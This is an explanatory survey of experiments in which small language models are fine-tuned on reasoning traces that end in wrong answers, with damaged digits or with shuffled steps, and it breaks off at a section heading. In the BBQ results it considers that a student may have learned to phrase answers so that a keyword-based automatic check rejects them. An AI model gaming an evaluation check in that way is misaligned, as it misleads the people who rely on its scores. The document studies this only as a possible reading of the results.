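# What models learn from reasoning traces that are well structured but wrong

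## What is a wrong but well-structured trace, and how is a model trained on one?

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given a problem in mathematics or programming, most current models write out their working before stating an answer. Researchers call this working a reasoning trace, or a chain of thought. A trace may take three lines for a school arithmetic problem, but for hard problems it can get so long that developers cut it off during training, typically at 16,000 or 32,000 tokens (Hwang, Yun and colleagues, *Revisiting Complete Reasoning Traces for Post-Training*, 2026).

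Many models learn to reason this way by imitation. Developers have one model, the teacher, write traces for a large set of problems, then train another model, the student, to reproduce them. Developers have mostly assumed that those traces should end in right answers. In *Shape of Thought*, Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) trained small models on traces that all ended in wrong answers, and in most of their tests the models still got better at solving problems. The students can't have improved by learning a stock of correct solutions, because the traces didn't contain any.

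### Three traces for one puzzle

Countdown, a number game from a television show, illustrates this. The player must combine a few given numbers with +, −, × and ÷ to reach a target. In the version that Chandra and colleagues use, every number must appear exactly once. The game suits this research because it takes planning and search but very little mathematical knowledge, and a few lines of code can check an answer. *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 25, 30, 3 and 4 with a target of 32, which can be reached with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

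Take three invented traces for that puzzle. A right-answer trace, meaning one whose final answer passes the check, could be as short as this:

> 30 − 25 = 5. Adding 3 gives 8. 8 × 4 = 32, which is the target. Answer: (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

A wrong-answer trace fails the check, but it can still contain a sensible attempt at the problem:

> I'll start with the big numbers. 30 + 25 = 55, 55 − 3 = 52, and 52 − 4 = 48. The target is 32, so this is too high. I'll work backwards instead. 32 = 8 × 4, so I need to make 8 from 30, 25 and 3. 25 + 3 = 28, and 30 − 28 = 8. Then 8 × 4 = 32. Answer: (30 − (25 + 3)) × 4.

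The slip is in "30 − 28 = 8". The difference is 2, so the final expression comes to 8 instead of 32. And then there are lucky traces:

> 30 − 25 = 6. Adding 3 gives 8. 8 × 4 = 32. Answer: (30 − 25 + 3) × 4.

Here 30 − 25 should be 5, and 6 + 3 should be 9. The two errors cancel, and the last line is correct.

Three properties of such texts are easy to confuse. *Answer correctness* depends only on the last line, where the expression must obey the rules and equal 32. *Trace validity* requires every step to follow from the problem and the steps before it. *Structure* is the order and logical connection of the steps, including checks, revisions and changes of approach. The trace's *content* is its particular numbers and facts.

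| Trace | Final answer | Every step valid? | Checks and changes of approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right-answer | Right | Yes | One comparison with the target |
| Wrong-answer | Wrong | No, one false subtraction | A failed attempt, a check, a fresh start from the target |
| Lucky | Right | No, two false sums | None |

If every step is valid, including the one that states the answer, then the answer is right. But a trace can contain an invalid step and still reach the right answer, as the lucky trace does. Neither the validity of the steps nor the correctness of the answer is much of a guide to structure. Of the three traces above, the wrong-answer trace has by far the most structure. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues track four reasoning habits: verification (checking a result), backtracking (abandoning a failing approach), subgoal setting (splitting off an intermediate step) and backward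 chaining (reasoning from the target towards the inputs). The wrong-answer trace has all four and one bad subtraction, which is roughly what "wrong but well structured" means.

Many wrong traces are not well structured. Chandra and colleagues also asked a model to write deliberately flawed solutions. For a question about how many lemons make four gallons of lemonade, it took the ratio of lemons to gallons and multiplied it by the square root of the number of lemons. The result is laid out like a worked solution, but the steps don't follow logically from one another.

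Lucky traces, on the other hand, occur without anyone trying to produce them. One problem in *Shape of Thought* asks how many four-course programmes a student can choose from six courses if the student must take English and at least one of two mathematics courses. The answer is 9. In one trace, the teacher counted the same three programmes three times and got 9 by accident. In another, it split the cases correctly but counted 6 programmes each for two of them instead of 3, and got 15. A check of the final answer keeps the first trace and discards the second, even though the second used a better method.

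Chandra and colleagues read ten right-answer traces from each of two teacher models and judged the reasoning wrong in four from one teacher and two from the other. They also read ten wrong-answer traces from each and found only minor problems in six and seven, respectively. These samples are far too small to show how common such mismatches between answer and reasoning are. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) had people mark individual steps in solutions to school word problems. Between 3.4% and 19.8% of the solutions with right answers contained at least one bad step, depending on how the team had trained the model and chosen its answers, though the annotators often disagreed.

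In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models on synthetic word problems where a program can check whether each step uses the right quantities. Every training trace was valid. On problems with 15 operations, the longest in the training data, only 0.5% of right answers came with an invalid trace. With 23 operations, the figure was 31.6%. Just over half of those invalid traces had no errors in syntax or arithmetic but used a quantity that didn't belong in the step, which is hard to spot without the problem's full solution. These are tiny models on an artificial task, so the percentages won't carry over to large systems, but the results show that models trained only on valid traces can still reach right answers through invalid ones.

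### How the student learns from a trace

Developers usually get traces by having a capable model attempt each problem many times. Chandra and colleagues sampled 64 solutions per problem, with the randomness set high enough for the attempts to differ. A program then sorted the traces into right and wrong by comparing each final answer with the reference answer. For each problem that had both kinds, the researchers drew one right trace and one wrong trace at random. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues instead told Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet which habits to use on a set of Countdown puzzles, and forbade the others when they wanted to isolate a habit. They also built a set of traces that had all four habits but only wrong solutions.

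In both cases, the wrong-answer traces come from a competent model that attempted the problem and failed, so they are far from random text. They are also untidy. Hwang and colleagues found repeated checks, backtracking and needless elaboration in the middle of typical teacher traces, including ones that developers use as standard training data.

The student then goes through supervised fine-tuning, which means further training to predict given texts token by token. Call the problem x, and call the tokens of the trace, up to and including the final answer, y₁, y₂ and so on. At each position the student has the problem and the teacher's text so far, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training adjusts the student's parameters, θ, to lower this loss:

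L(θ) = − Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

The sum runs over all the tokens of a trace, and training repeats it for every trace. Tokens to which the student gave a low probability add a lot to the sum, while those with a probability near 1 add almost nothing. Pipelines commonly leave the question out of the sum. *RECAST* (2026), a system for building such data, applies the loss only to the part the student must generate.

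In the bad subtraction, the student might give "2" a probability of 0.9 and "8" a probability of 0.02 after "30 − 28 =". The trace continues with "8", so this position would add −ln 0.02, or about 3.9, to the loss. If the trace had continued with "2", the position would have added about 0.1. Training therefore pushes the student towards the wrong result, and pushes harder there than at tokens the student already expected. The loss does not depend on the reference answer or on whether a step is true.

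But every other token, including those in "Too high", "work backwards instead" and "I need to make 8", enters the loss in the same way, and the false sum is only one of about a hundred tokens in this trace. Because the moves recur across traces while the mistakes vary, you'd expect a model trained on thousands of examples to learn the moves more strongly than any particular mistake. Chandra and colleagues suggest something similar, citing earlier research in which neural networks learned consistent patterns before they fitted noise. They offer this as a reason why their result is plausible, but their experiments don't isolate the effect.

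Reinforcement learning, the other main way of training models to reason, takes limited account of correctness. The model writes its own attempts, and training pushes it towards those that score well. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, the score for the first model, R1-Zero, depended on whether the final answer was right and whether the output had the required format. It did not depend on whether the reasoning steps were right. Supervised fine-tuning has no such score, so developers can account for correctness only beforehand, when they choose the traces the student will train on.

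### Where answer filtering came from

The usual way of deciding is answer filtering: keep the traces with right answers and discard the rest. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, gave it the form that later work took over. They had problems with known answers but no worked solutions, and a model of six billion parameters, GPT-J, that could produce rough reasoning if it had a few examples to follow. Their loop went like this:

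1. The model writes a trace and an answer for every problem.
2. A program keeps the traces whose answer matches the known one.
3. The researchers fine-tune the original model on those traces, and use the improved model to start again.

The method relies on Zelikman and colleagues' explicit assumption that traces leading to right answers are better than traces leading to wrong ones. They also show that the training loop approximates a simple form of reinforcement learning in which a right answer receives a reward of 1 and a wrong answer receives 0. A failed attempt therefore contributes nothing to training, even if most of its reasoning was good.

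The model soon stopped improving because it could not solve any of the remaining problems. The remedy was to show the model the right answer as a hint, have it write a trace leading to that answer, and then train it on the trace without the hint. With this addition, the model scored 72.5% on a test of commonsense questions, close to the 73.0% scored by a model thirty times larger that was fine-tuned to give answers directly. On school word problems, it scored 10.7%, compared with 5.8% for the same model trained on answers alone.

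Answer filtering became routine largely because it is easy to automate. A program can compare two final answers in a fraction of a second, so the method scales to any number of traces. Judging the steps of a trace takes a person who understands the problem, and Uesato and colleagues got usable step-by-step labels for only 1,560 solutions. The assumption behind answer filtering also sounds like common sense. *LightReasoner* (2025) described the practice as common in recent work, and DeepSeek-R1's training included a stage of it. *RECAST* (October 2026) still drops every trace whose answer disagrees with the reference.

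Filtering traces by their final answer can keep ones with bad reasoning, a weakness known from the start. A model that guesses on a question with five options is right a fifth of the time, and Zelikman and colleagues left filtering out bad reasoning in such cases as an open problem. When they sampled with more randomness to get more data, more traces reached the right answer through wrong reasoning, and the resulting models performed worse. *Certified Deductive Reasoning with Language Models* (2023) similarly reports that training on every trace that reached the right answer brought no meaningful improvement on logic puzzles, where guessing often succeeds.

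The filter also discards traces that may be useful, as an early Countdown experiment hinted. In *Stream of Search (SoS)*, Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained one model from scratch on the shortest correct solutions to 500,000 puzzles. They trained another on the full records of simple search programs working on the same puzzles, including dead ends. Only about 57% of those searches reached the target. On new puzzles, the model trained on clean solutions got 26% right, and the model trained on search records got 51%. Because the records mixed successes with failures, the experiment doesn't show how much the failures contributed. To measure what a student model gains from the discarded traces, researchers need a training set in which every answer is wrong.

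The other open question is what else a trace can carry from teacher to student, and it applies to the traces developers keep as well as the ones they discard. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that a student can take over a teacher's way of breaking up problems, expressing uncertainty, using tools and deciding when to stop. It also lists the hidden transfer of a teacher's traits among the risks of model-written data. An answer check doesn't test for any of this, because it only compares the final line with a reference, while everything else in the trace goes into the loss.

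## Does a model improve when every training trace ends in a wrong answer?

Chandra and colleagues built training sets containing only wrong answers for four kinds of problem: competition mathematics (MATH), school word problems (GSM8K), short Python programs (MBPP) and Countdown. The students were small open models from Google (Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B), Meta (Llama-3.1-8B) and Alibaba (Qwen2.5-1.5B). The number before the "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. The teacher in the main experiments was Gemma-2-27B-IT, a larger model from the same family as the two Gemma students.

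Each student trained on one of three sets: solutions written by people, the teacher's right-answer traces, or the teacher's wrong-answer traces. Countdown has no human solutions, so its students trained on one of the two sets of traces. A program counted as wrong if it compiled but failed at least one test. A Countdown trace counted as wrong if it ended in an expression that obeyed the rules but missed the target. After up to ten passes over the data, the researchers gave the students new problems and counted correct final answers.

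The table shows each student's best score at any point in training, in percent. The "untrained" column gives the model's score before fine-tuning, first with a bare prompt and then with four worked examples in the prompt. A dash means the paper gives no figure.

| Test | Student | Untrained (bare / four examples) | Human solutions | Wrong-answer traces | Right-answer traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
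| MATH | Gemma-2-2B | 12 / 17 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| MATH | Gemma-2-9B | – | 30 | 32 | 34 |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 13 / 19 | 19 | 23 | 22 |
| MATH | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53 / 35 | 56 | 53 | 52 |
| GSM8K | Gemma-2-2B | 9 / 25 | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 4 / 39 | 39 | 59 | 58 |
| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 69 / 67 | 70 | 69 | 70 |
| MBPP | Gemma-2-2B | – | 22 | 26 | 29 |
| MBPP | Llama-3.1-8B | – | 40 | 43 | 49 |
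| MBPP | Qwen2.5-1.5B | – | 28 | 45 | 47 |
| Countdown | Gemma-2-2B | 0 / 6 | – | 16 | 36 |
| Countdown | Llama-3.1-8B | 0 / 16 | – | 21 | 38 |
| Countdown | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 / 9 | – | 18 | 34 |

Chandra and colleagues emphasise that wrong-answer traces beat human solutions in eight of the ten comparisons. But a developer who filters by answer already has the teacher's traces and must decide what to do with the failures, so the relevant comparison is with right-answer traces from the same teacher. Wrong-answer traces lose nine of those thirteen comparisons and win the other four by one or two points.

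Chandra and colleagues checked their result for Gemma-2-2B on MATH most thoroughly. The model scores 17% after training on human solutions, 19% after training on wrong-answer traces and 23% after training on right-answer traces. Repeating the three runs with five random seeds gave means of 16.2%, 18.3% and 22.3%, with 95% confidence intervals that don't overlap. They also tried six combinations of batch size and learning rate. Wrong-answer traces led to scores two or three points higher than human solutions in all six, and right-answer traces beat wrong-answer traces in five and tied in the sixth.

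Other rows are less reliable. The researchers chose each student's best checkpoint by its test score, which inflates the results of runs whose scores fluctuate. Averaged over all of training, Llama's scores on MATH are 17% with human solutions, 15% with wrong-answer traces and 18% with right-answer traces, so the apparent advantage of wrong-answer traces disappears.

On GSM8K, wrong-answer traces did as well as right-answer traces even on that average. But the teacher rarely failed at school word problems, so the researchers found a wrong-answer trace for only 594 of the 7,473 training problems and cut the other two sets to the same size. The wrong-answer set consists entirely of problems that the teacher failed at least once in 64 attempts, while the right-answer set was drawn at random from 6,913 traces. The wrong-answer problems were therefore probably harder, which could have made up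 for the wrong answers, so a lead of one or two points is weak evidence that wrong-answer traces are as good as right-answer ones.

On Countdown, by contrast, students trained on right-answer traces scored roughly twice as high as those trained on the same number of wrong-answer traces (7,131). Gemma-2-2B scored 36% against 16%. Chandra and colleagues attribute this to the precision the game requires. One of their examples shows what a student might learn from a failed trace. The task is to make 57 from 50, 42, 63 and 86. The successful trace takes 86 − 50 = 36, adds 63 and subtracts 42. The failed trace starts with 86 − 42 = 44, writes "63 − 6 = 57" without ever having made a 6, and then submits an expression worth 31. A student trained on thousands of failed traces gets many examples of searching, but none of a search that ends because it has reached the target.

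Llama-3.1-8B's score on GSM8K rises from 4% to 39% without any training when the prompt contains four worked examples. Most of that gain must come from the model working out what kind of output the test requires, rather than from better reasoning. Fine-tuning on any tidy set of solutions would teach the same thing, so the four-example score is the fairer baseline wherever it is higher than the bare-prompt score. Training on human solutions does no better than that baseline for Gemma-2-2B on MATH or for Llama on either mathematics test. Training on wrong-answer traces beats it by 2 points for Gemma-2-2B on MATH, 20 for Llama on GSM8K and between 5 and 10 on Countdown. But Qwen, which already solved 53% of MATH and 69% of GSM8K with a bare prompt, did not improve on either test when trained on the Gemma teacher's traces, right or wrong.

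### Why wrong-answer traces might help

Chandra and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that a model-written trace resembles what the student would have written, so the student can learn from it more easily than from a terse human solution. The second is that a trace with a wrong answer still contains many good steps.

Their first evidence for closeness is the loss at the start of training, which is low when the text is already predictable to the student. For Gemma-2-2B on MATH, it was 0.86 for human solutions, 0.57 for right-answer traces and 0.58 for wrong-answer traces. They then had the Gemma teacher paraphrase the human solutions, keeping the same logical steps and answer. On MATH, Gemma-2-2B rose from 17% to 20%, and Gemma-2-9B rose from 30% to 37%, which was higher than its score with any of the teacher's own traces. On MBPP, all three students gained between 5 and 18 points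 from paraphrased programs.

The wording of a correct solution therefore matters a good deal, but it is less clear whether closeness is the reason. Perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model, fell from 3.996 to 3.873 with the paraphrasing, which is a small change for a seven-point gain in the larger model. The paraphrase also changed more than the style. In the example that Chandra and colleagues print, about the chance that a random point in a square lies within a circle, the rewritten solution explains the argument step by step and ends with the standard "Final Answer" line, while the human solution stops at π/16. A student that has learned to explain each step and to state its answer in the expected place could score higher for those reasons alone.

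Closeness also can't fully explain the results, because the text closest to a student should be its own. Chandra and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B on its own wrong-answer traces, and it peaked at 15% on MATH, below the 17% it reached when trained on human solutions. With wrong-answer traces from the 27-billion-parameter teacher, it reached 19%. Wrong-answer traces seem to help more when a more capable model wrote them.

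A low training loss does not reliably indicate useful data. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) compares student models trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1-0528 with those trained on traces from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The students trained on DeepSeek traces had a much lower training loss but did clearly worse on reasoning tests.

For partial correctness, Chandra and colleagues write down a simple model of what the student sees:

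P_mix(y | x) = λ P_c(y | x) + (1 − λ) P_e(y | x)

Here x is the problem, y is the trace, P_c is the distribution over correct reasoning steps, P_e is the distribution over incorrect ones, and λ is the proportion of steps that are correct. Right-answer and wrong-answer sets are then both mixtures that differ in λ. The researchers don't estimate λ for any of their sets, so the formula describes their idea but isn't evidence for it. It also doesn't account for where an error occurs, although a bad first step can spoil everything after it.

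Their small hand check gives a hint about λ. For the Gemma teacher, 4 of the 10 traces with right answers were fundamentally flawed, and 4 of the 10 with wrong answers were fully incorrect. If those proportions held across the whole set, sorting by final answer would separate good reasoning from bad rather poorly, and the two sets should train students about equally well, as they nearly do on MATH.

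The researchers also lowered λ deliberately by mixing nonsense solutions, like the one about lemonade, with traces that had right answers. They varied the proportions and trained Gemma-2-2B on each mixture.

| Share of deliberately flawed traces | MATH score | Loss at the start of training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (right-answer traces only) | 23% | 0.57 |
| 25% | 18% | 0.55 |
| 50% | 14% | 0.59 |
| 75% | 12% | 0.58 |
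| 100% | 8% | 0.59 |

When a quarter of the traces were flawed, the student still scored slightly above the 17% it reached with human solutions. Training on ordinary wrong-answer traces, which gave 19%, therefore lowered the score about as much as replacing a fifth to a quarter of the good traces with nonsense. Each flawed trace replaced a good one, so some of the decline may come from having fewer good examples. That can't explain the last row, because Gemma-2-2B solved 12% of the problems with a bare prompt before any training and did worse after training on pure nonsense.

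The loss column is the more interesting one, I'd argue for anyone tempted by the closeness explanation.

 

By that measure, the nonsense was as close to the student as the good traces were, yet the student scored 23% after training on the good traces and 8% after training on the nonsense. Closeness may help explain why model-written text is easy to learn from, but what the student learns depends on what the steps contain.

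### A larger comparison with newer models

In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) again compared training on right-answer and wrong-answer traces, using more traces and newer models. They found a much smaller disadvantage from training on wrong answers. They had Qwen3-4B attempt 3,000 competition problems 16 times each, which produced 22,222 right-answer traces and 25,778 wrong-answer traces. They then trained each student on only one set. The scores below are average percentages on five mathematics tests for students trained with the usual loss.

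| Student | Untrained | Right-answer traces | Wrong-answer traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 6.9 | 26.5 | 25.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 19.1 | 42.8 | 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.1 | 39.2 | 38.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 17.5 | 29.2 | 26.7 |

Across these runs and a second set that used a different loss, Yu and colleagues calculate that models trained on wrong-answer traces averaged 97.7% of the accuracy of models trained on right-answer traces, and 94.7% of the gain. Llama kept less of its gain than average, about 79% according to the table.

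The pattern held with a different teacher, Google's Gemma3-12B-it, and with science questions instead of mathematics. It weakened slightly with much longer traces, where Qwen3-4B-Base scored 46.5% after training on right answers and 44.4% after training on wrong ones. Students were also tested on the same problems they had trained on. Qwen3-4B-Base solved about 13% of these before training. It solved 34.6% after training on wrong answers to them, close to the 36.4% it solved after training on right ones. A student that had memorised the wrong answers would have got worse.

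This does not prove that correctness is irrelevant, because the two sets also differ in other ways. Yu and colleagues did not match them problem by problem, so the wrong-answer set has a larger share of hard problems, which produce more failures. It is also 16% larger. Both differences could hide part of the harm from training on wrong answers.

The other reason is that many of the failed traces were nearly correct, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. In their example, the problem is to multiply 8/4 × 12/8 and so on up to 2008/2004. The failed trace correctly cancels the neighbouring terms, but it starts counting at 2 instead of 1 and gets 503/2 instead of 502. Yu and colleagues limit their conclusion to local errors like this one and leave open what happens when the reasoning fails completely. The nonsense traces in the Gemma experiment suggest that the result would be very different.

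Adding wrong-answer traces can also help when right-answer traces are scarce. Trained on only 512 right-answer traces, Qwen3-1.7B-Base averaged 20.4% on the mathematics tests. Adding five wrong-answer traces for each right one raised this to 26.4%. Some of that gain may come from having six times as much data, and the benefit shrank as the number of right-answer traces grew. *Learning from Mistakes* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2026) also reports that adding wrong-answer traces to right-answer ones improved results outside the training domain.

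### Reading comprehension

The clearest counter-evidence comes from outside mathematics. In *Reasoning Towards Fairness*, Kabra, Jha and Reddy (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B on reasoning traces for SQuAD-v2, a set of questions about short passages, including some questions that the passage doesn't answer. The traces came from a 32-billion-parameter teacher model that had itself learned from DeepSeek-R1. Their method, ReGiFT, normally keeps only traces with right answers. To test whether that filter mattered, they also trained one student only on traces with wrong answers and another on all the traces.

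The students were tested on BBQ, a benchmark that checks whether a model relies on stereotypes. Each question concerns people of different ages, religions or nationalities. In half of the conditions, the passage contains the information needed to answer the question. In the other half it doesn't, and the correct response is to say so. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Training traces | Age | Religion | Nationality |
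|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 46.8 | 49.5 | 42.1 |
| Right answers only | 75.6 | 87.3 | 86.5 |
| All traces | 63.7 | 72.4 | 69.8 |
| Wrong answers only | 15.9 | 13.4 | 14.4 |

In this experiment, training on wrong answers was far worse than no training. Kabra and colleagues don't give the sizes of the three sets, but a shortage of data is unlikely to be the reason, because scores barely changed in a separate experiment when they used only a fifth of the right-answer traces.

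The scores are suspiciously low. BBQ questions have three possible answers (one group, the other group, or "unknown"), so random guessing would be right about a third of the time. This student scored 11% to 16%, whether or not the passage settled the question. Losing reasoning ability would push a model's score towards chance, not below it. Either the student learned to give wrong answers in some systematic way, or it learned to phrase its answers so that the automatic check, which looks for particular words, rejected them. We can't tell which from the published scores.

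Reading comprehension may behave differently from mathematics because its wrong traces contain less useful work, though none of these studies has tested this. A mathematics trace can contain dozens of sound steps around one slip, while answering a question about a short passage takes little more than finding the right phrase or noticing that it's missing. The teacher's errors in reading comprehension may also be of the same few kinds, such as answering a question that has no answer, which would make them easier to learn than the varied slips in mathematics.

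### When the student writes the traces itself

A different line of work is sometimes taken to show that students absorb a teacher's reasoning and not its answers. It concerns on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the traces and the teacher only scores them. For each token yₜ that the student has written in response to a problem x, the training program computes

Aₜ = log p_teacher(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁) − log p_student(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

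Whatever the reference answer is, training makes the token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did (so Aₜ is positive), and less likely if the teacher gave it a lower one.

In *Every Coin Has Two Sides*, Li, Kong and colleagues (2026) tested whether it matters if the teacher can solve the training problems. They sampled four teacher responses to each problem in a large mathematics collection and built three sets of 25,000 problems: ones the teacher solved all four times, ones it never solved, and a random selection. Students trained on the three sets reached nearly identical accuracy on six mathematics tests, for every pairing of teacher and student they tested. Li and colleagues conclude that students learn the teacher's patterns of reasoning rather than its answers to particular problems.

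That conclusion fits their data, but it doesn't directly apply to imitation. The student in this set-up never sees the teacher's failed attempt, so it can't copy the teacher's false steps. A teacher that can't finish a problem may still judge the next token in another model's attempt well, much as a chess player can reject a bad move without seeing how to win. "Never solved" here means that the teacher failed in all four tries, so these problems may include some that it would sometimes get right.

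Another of their experiments comes closer to training on wrong answers. During training, they kept only the problems that the student had just failed on all four attempts, so the traces that the teacher scored should all have ended in wrong answers. One student averaged 41.4%, the same as without this restriction, and a larger one averaged 52.1%, compared with 52.4% without it. So when a teacher corrected every token, it made almost no difference that the attempts had failed.

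The choice of problems can still matter. Li and colleagues found that students trained on easy GSM8K problems finished within two points of students trained on very hard ones, using about 8,000 problems of each kind. Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Count*, used only 48 problems and a 30-billion-parameter teacher not derived from the student's starting model. Their student scored 42.8% on competition mathematics after training on problems from DeepMath, a harder collection, but 31.1% after GSM8K. The gap barely narrowed when the GSM8K student received about as much training text as the DeepMath student, so the short traces that easy problems produce don't explain it alone. Wang and colleagues also found that the ranking of mathematics and programming problems reversed when the teacher was trained on code instead of mathematics, even when the test was mathematics.

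## Which parts of a trace can be damaged without losing the gain?

To find out which parts of a trace a student needs, researchers can take good traces, damage one feature and train on the result. Comparing failed traces with successful ones can't show this, because they differ in too many ways. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) ran many such damage tests in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*. Their student was Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from Alibaba, and their teacher was QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model also from Alibaba. The undamaged training set had 4,618 traces with correct answers to mathematics problems. Each trace has a long block of "thoughts", including checks and dead ends, followed by a tidy worked solution.

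Li and colleagues damaged the content in three ways. They used traces with wrong answers instead of right ones, replaced a share of the digits with random digits, and removed a share of the sentences that a smaller model had found to contain words like "Wait" and "Alternatively". To damage the structure, they had a model split the thoughts into steps at each check, backtrack or change of approach, then deleted steps, shuffled them, or replaced them with steps from other traces. These structural edits left the solution block unchanged, so every such trace still ended in a correct worked solution.

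The table gives each student's average percentage score on four mathematics tests and its score on one of them, AIME 2024. The last column shows how much of the 12-point gain from correct traces each student kept.

| Training traces | Average | AIME 2024 | Gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.2 | 16.7 | – |
| Correct | 66.3 | 40.0 | 100% |
| Wrong answers | 63.1 | 30.0 | 73% |
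| 20% of digits random | 64.5 | 30.0 | 85% |
| 50% of digits random | 64.2 | 36.7 | 83% |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0 | 30.0 | 64% |
| All digits random | 2.7 | 0.0 | None |
| 20% of keywords removed | 62.3 | 33.3 | 67% |
| 50% of keywords removed | 65.9 | 36.7 | 97% |
| All keywords removed | 63.0 | 33.3 | 72% |
| 33% of steps shuffled | 62.3 | 33.3 | 67% |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2 | 26.7 | 25% |
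| All steps shuffled | 56.1 | 23.3 | 16% |
| 33% of steps deleted | 62.3 | 23.3 | 67% |
| 67% of steps deleted | 53.5 | 26.7 | None |
| All steps deleted | 49.5 | 13.3 | None |
| 33% foreign steps | 63.7 | 33.3 | 78% |
| 67% foreign steps | 52.0 | 20.0 | None |
| All foreign steps | 44.5 | 10.0 | None |

The paper's table lists 56.7 as the untrained model's average, but the four scores beside it average 54.2, the figure the paper uses elsewhere. The model trained on fully shuffled traces kept about a sixth of the gain if the baseline is 54.2, but seems to have lost a little from training if it is 56.7.

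Li and colleagues conclude that students learn from the structure of a trace and that the content of individual steps hardly matters. The large gaps in the table support at least the first of these claims, but the small gaps are weak evidence. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the drop from 40% to 30% with wrong-answer traces means the student solved nine problems instead of twelve. Those three problems account for 2.5 of the 3.2 points by which wrong answers lowered the average. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine smaller reasoning models 20 times each and found that scores varied by 5 to 15 points between random seeds, most on AIME and on AMC 2023, another of the four tests. They recommend averaging at least ten runs. Every AIME score in the table corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 30, as you'd expect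 if the student attempted each problem only once.

In the keyword rows, removing a fifth of the keywords appears to do more harm than removing all of them, which makes sense only as noise. The table is therefore too noisy to rank wrong answers, missing keywords and partly random digits by how much harm they do. Shuffling, however, also lowers scores on the larger tests. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the student trained on fully shuffled traces scored 81.8%, compared with 89.2% for the student trained on correct traces and 84.8% for the untrained model.

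### Why random digits do so little harm

A student can learn mathematics from traces in which 70% of the digits are random. This is less surprising given that the right digit still appears 37% of the time (30% untouched and 7% restored by chance, since one random digit in ten matches the original), while each of the nine wrong digits appears only 7% of the time. A student that can work out the right digit lowers its loss by giving that digit the highest probability, and it will then be correct whenever it writes its most probable token. When all the digits are random, each of the ten appears equally often. The student then lowers its loss by writing numbers at random, and the average falls to 2.7%.

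The student can work out the right digit only if the text before it contains enough information. Havrilla and Iyer (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, studied this with a 410-million-parameter model and program-written traces for tasks such as adding numbers and finding the median of a list. In one version, they changed digits after the program had finished, so a wrong digit had no effect on later steps. The student still learned addition perfectly with 70% of the digits changed, but failed completely at 90%. In the other version, they changed values while the program was running, so each error affected the rest of the trace. Students then failed on every task once the error rate passed 50%, and had trouble with the median task from about 30%.

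Havrilla and Iyer suggest that a student model can ignore a wrong digit and use other steps that still contain the right value. If the error has spread, the later steps all contain it, and the student has no correct value to use instead.

The random digits in the Qwen experiment don't carry over into later steps, so they are milder damage than a teacher's real mistakes, which usually do. In the invented Countdown trace at the start of this report, for example, the false result 30 − 28 = 8 is used in the final expression. Traces with real mistakes are probably usable because they contain few of them, but the digit experiment can't show how many a trace can contain and still be useful for training.

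### Steps in the wrong order

Students trained on structurally damaged traces learned the style of reasoning very well. After training on fully shuffled traces, the student used the listed keywords 210 times in an average AIME response, compared with 143 after correct traces, and wrote about 18,000 tokens instead of 13,000. More than 92% of its responses opened with a phrase like "Wait" or "Alternatively", although there was nothing yet to reconsider. Students trained on traces with foreign steps would announce a "Case 2" without any Case 1. When two thirds of the steps were foreign, the student's AIME responses were almost as long as normal and contained more keywords, but its average score was still below the untrained model's. Long responses with many second thoughts therefore don't show that a student has learned to reason.

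A student trained on traces with every step deleted sees only the worked solutions. Its AIME responses averaged 620 tokens, and it scored 49.5% overall, almost five points below the untrained model, although every text it had trained on was correct. Li and colleagues also trained the model on short solutions from NuminaMath, a public collection of mathematics problems, and its average fell to 43.8%. They infer that a student needs examples of errors and dead ends. But deleting the steps also left the student writing very short responses, so the experiment can't separate the effect of losing dead ends from the effect of length.

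Shuffling a trace does harm even though it keeps the length. A good explanation is that a model can do only a limited amount of computation for each token it writes. In an ordered trace, each result follows from earlier text, but shuffling can put a result before its derivation. Training then pushes the student to produce the result without the steps that lead to it. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) proposes exploiting this weakness to stop others from training on a company's traces. A model rewrites each trace to put every intermediate conclusion before its reasoning. People can still follow the text, perhaps more easily, but a student would have to learn to guess the conclusions.

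Shuffling also makes structure and content hard to separate. It leaves each step intact but changes which steps the student could have worked out from the text before them. A number that was predictable in the original trace may be unpredictable in the shuffled version, much like a random digit.

The order of a trace's lines matters much less when a model reads a finished trace than when it has to write one. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) shuffled the lines of finished traces and had three models use them to answer mathematics, programming and science questions. Accuracy barely fell. Without the trace, two of the models solved none of the AIME 2025 problems. A finished trace already contains the important results, so the model mostly has to find them, whereas a student writing a trace must produce each result in turn.

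### Traces from another maze

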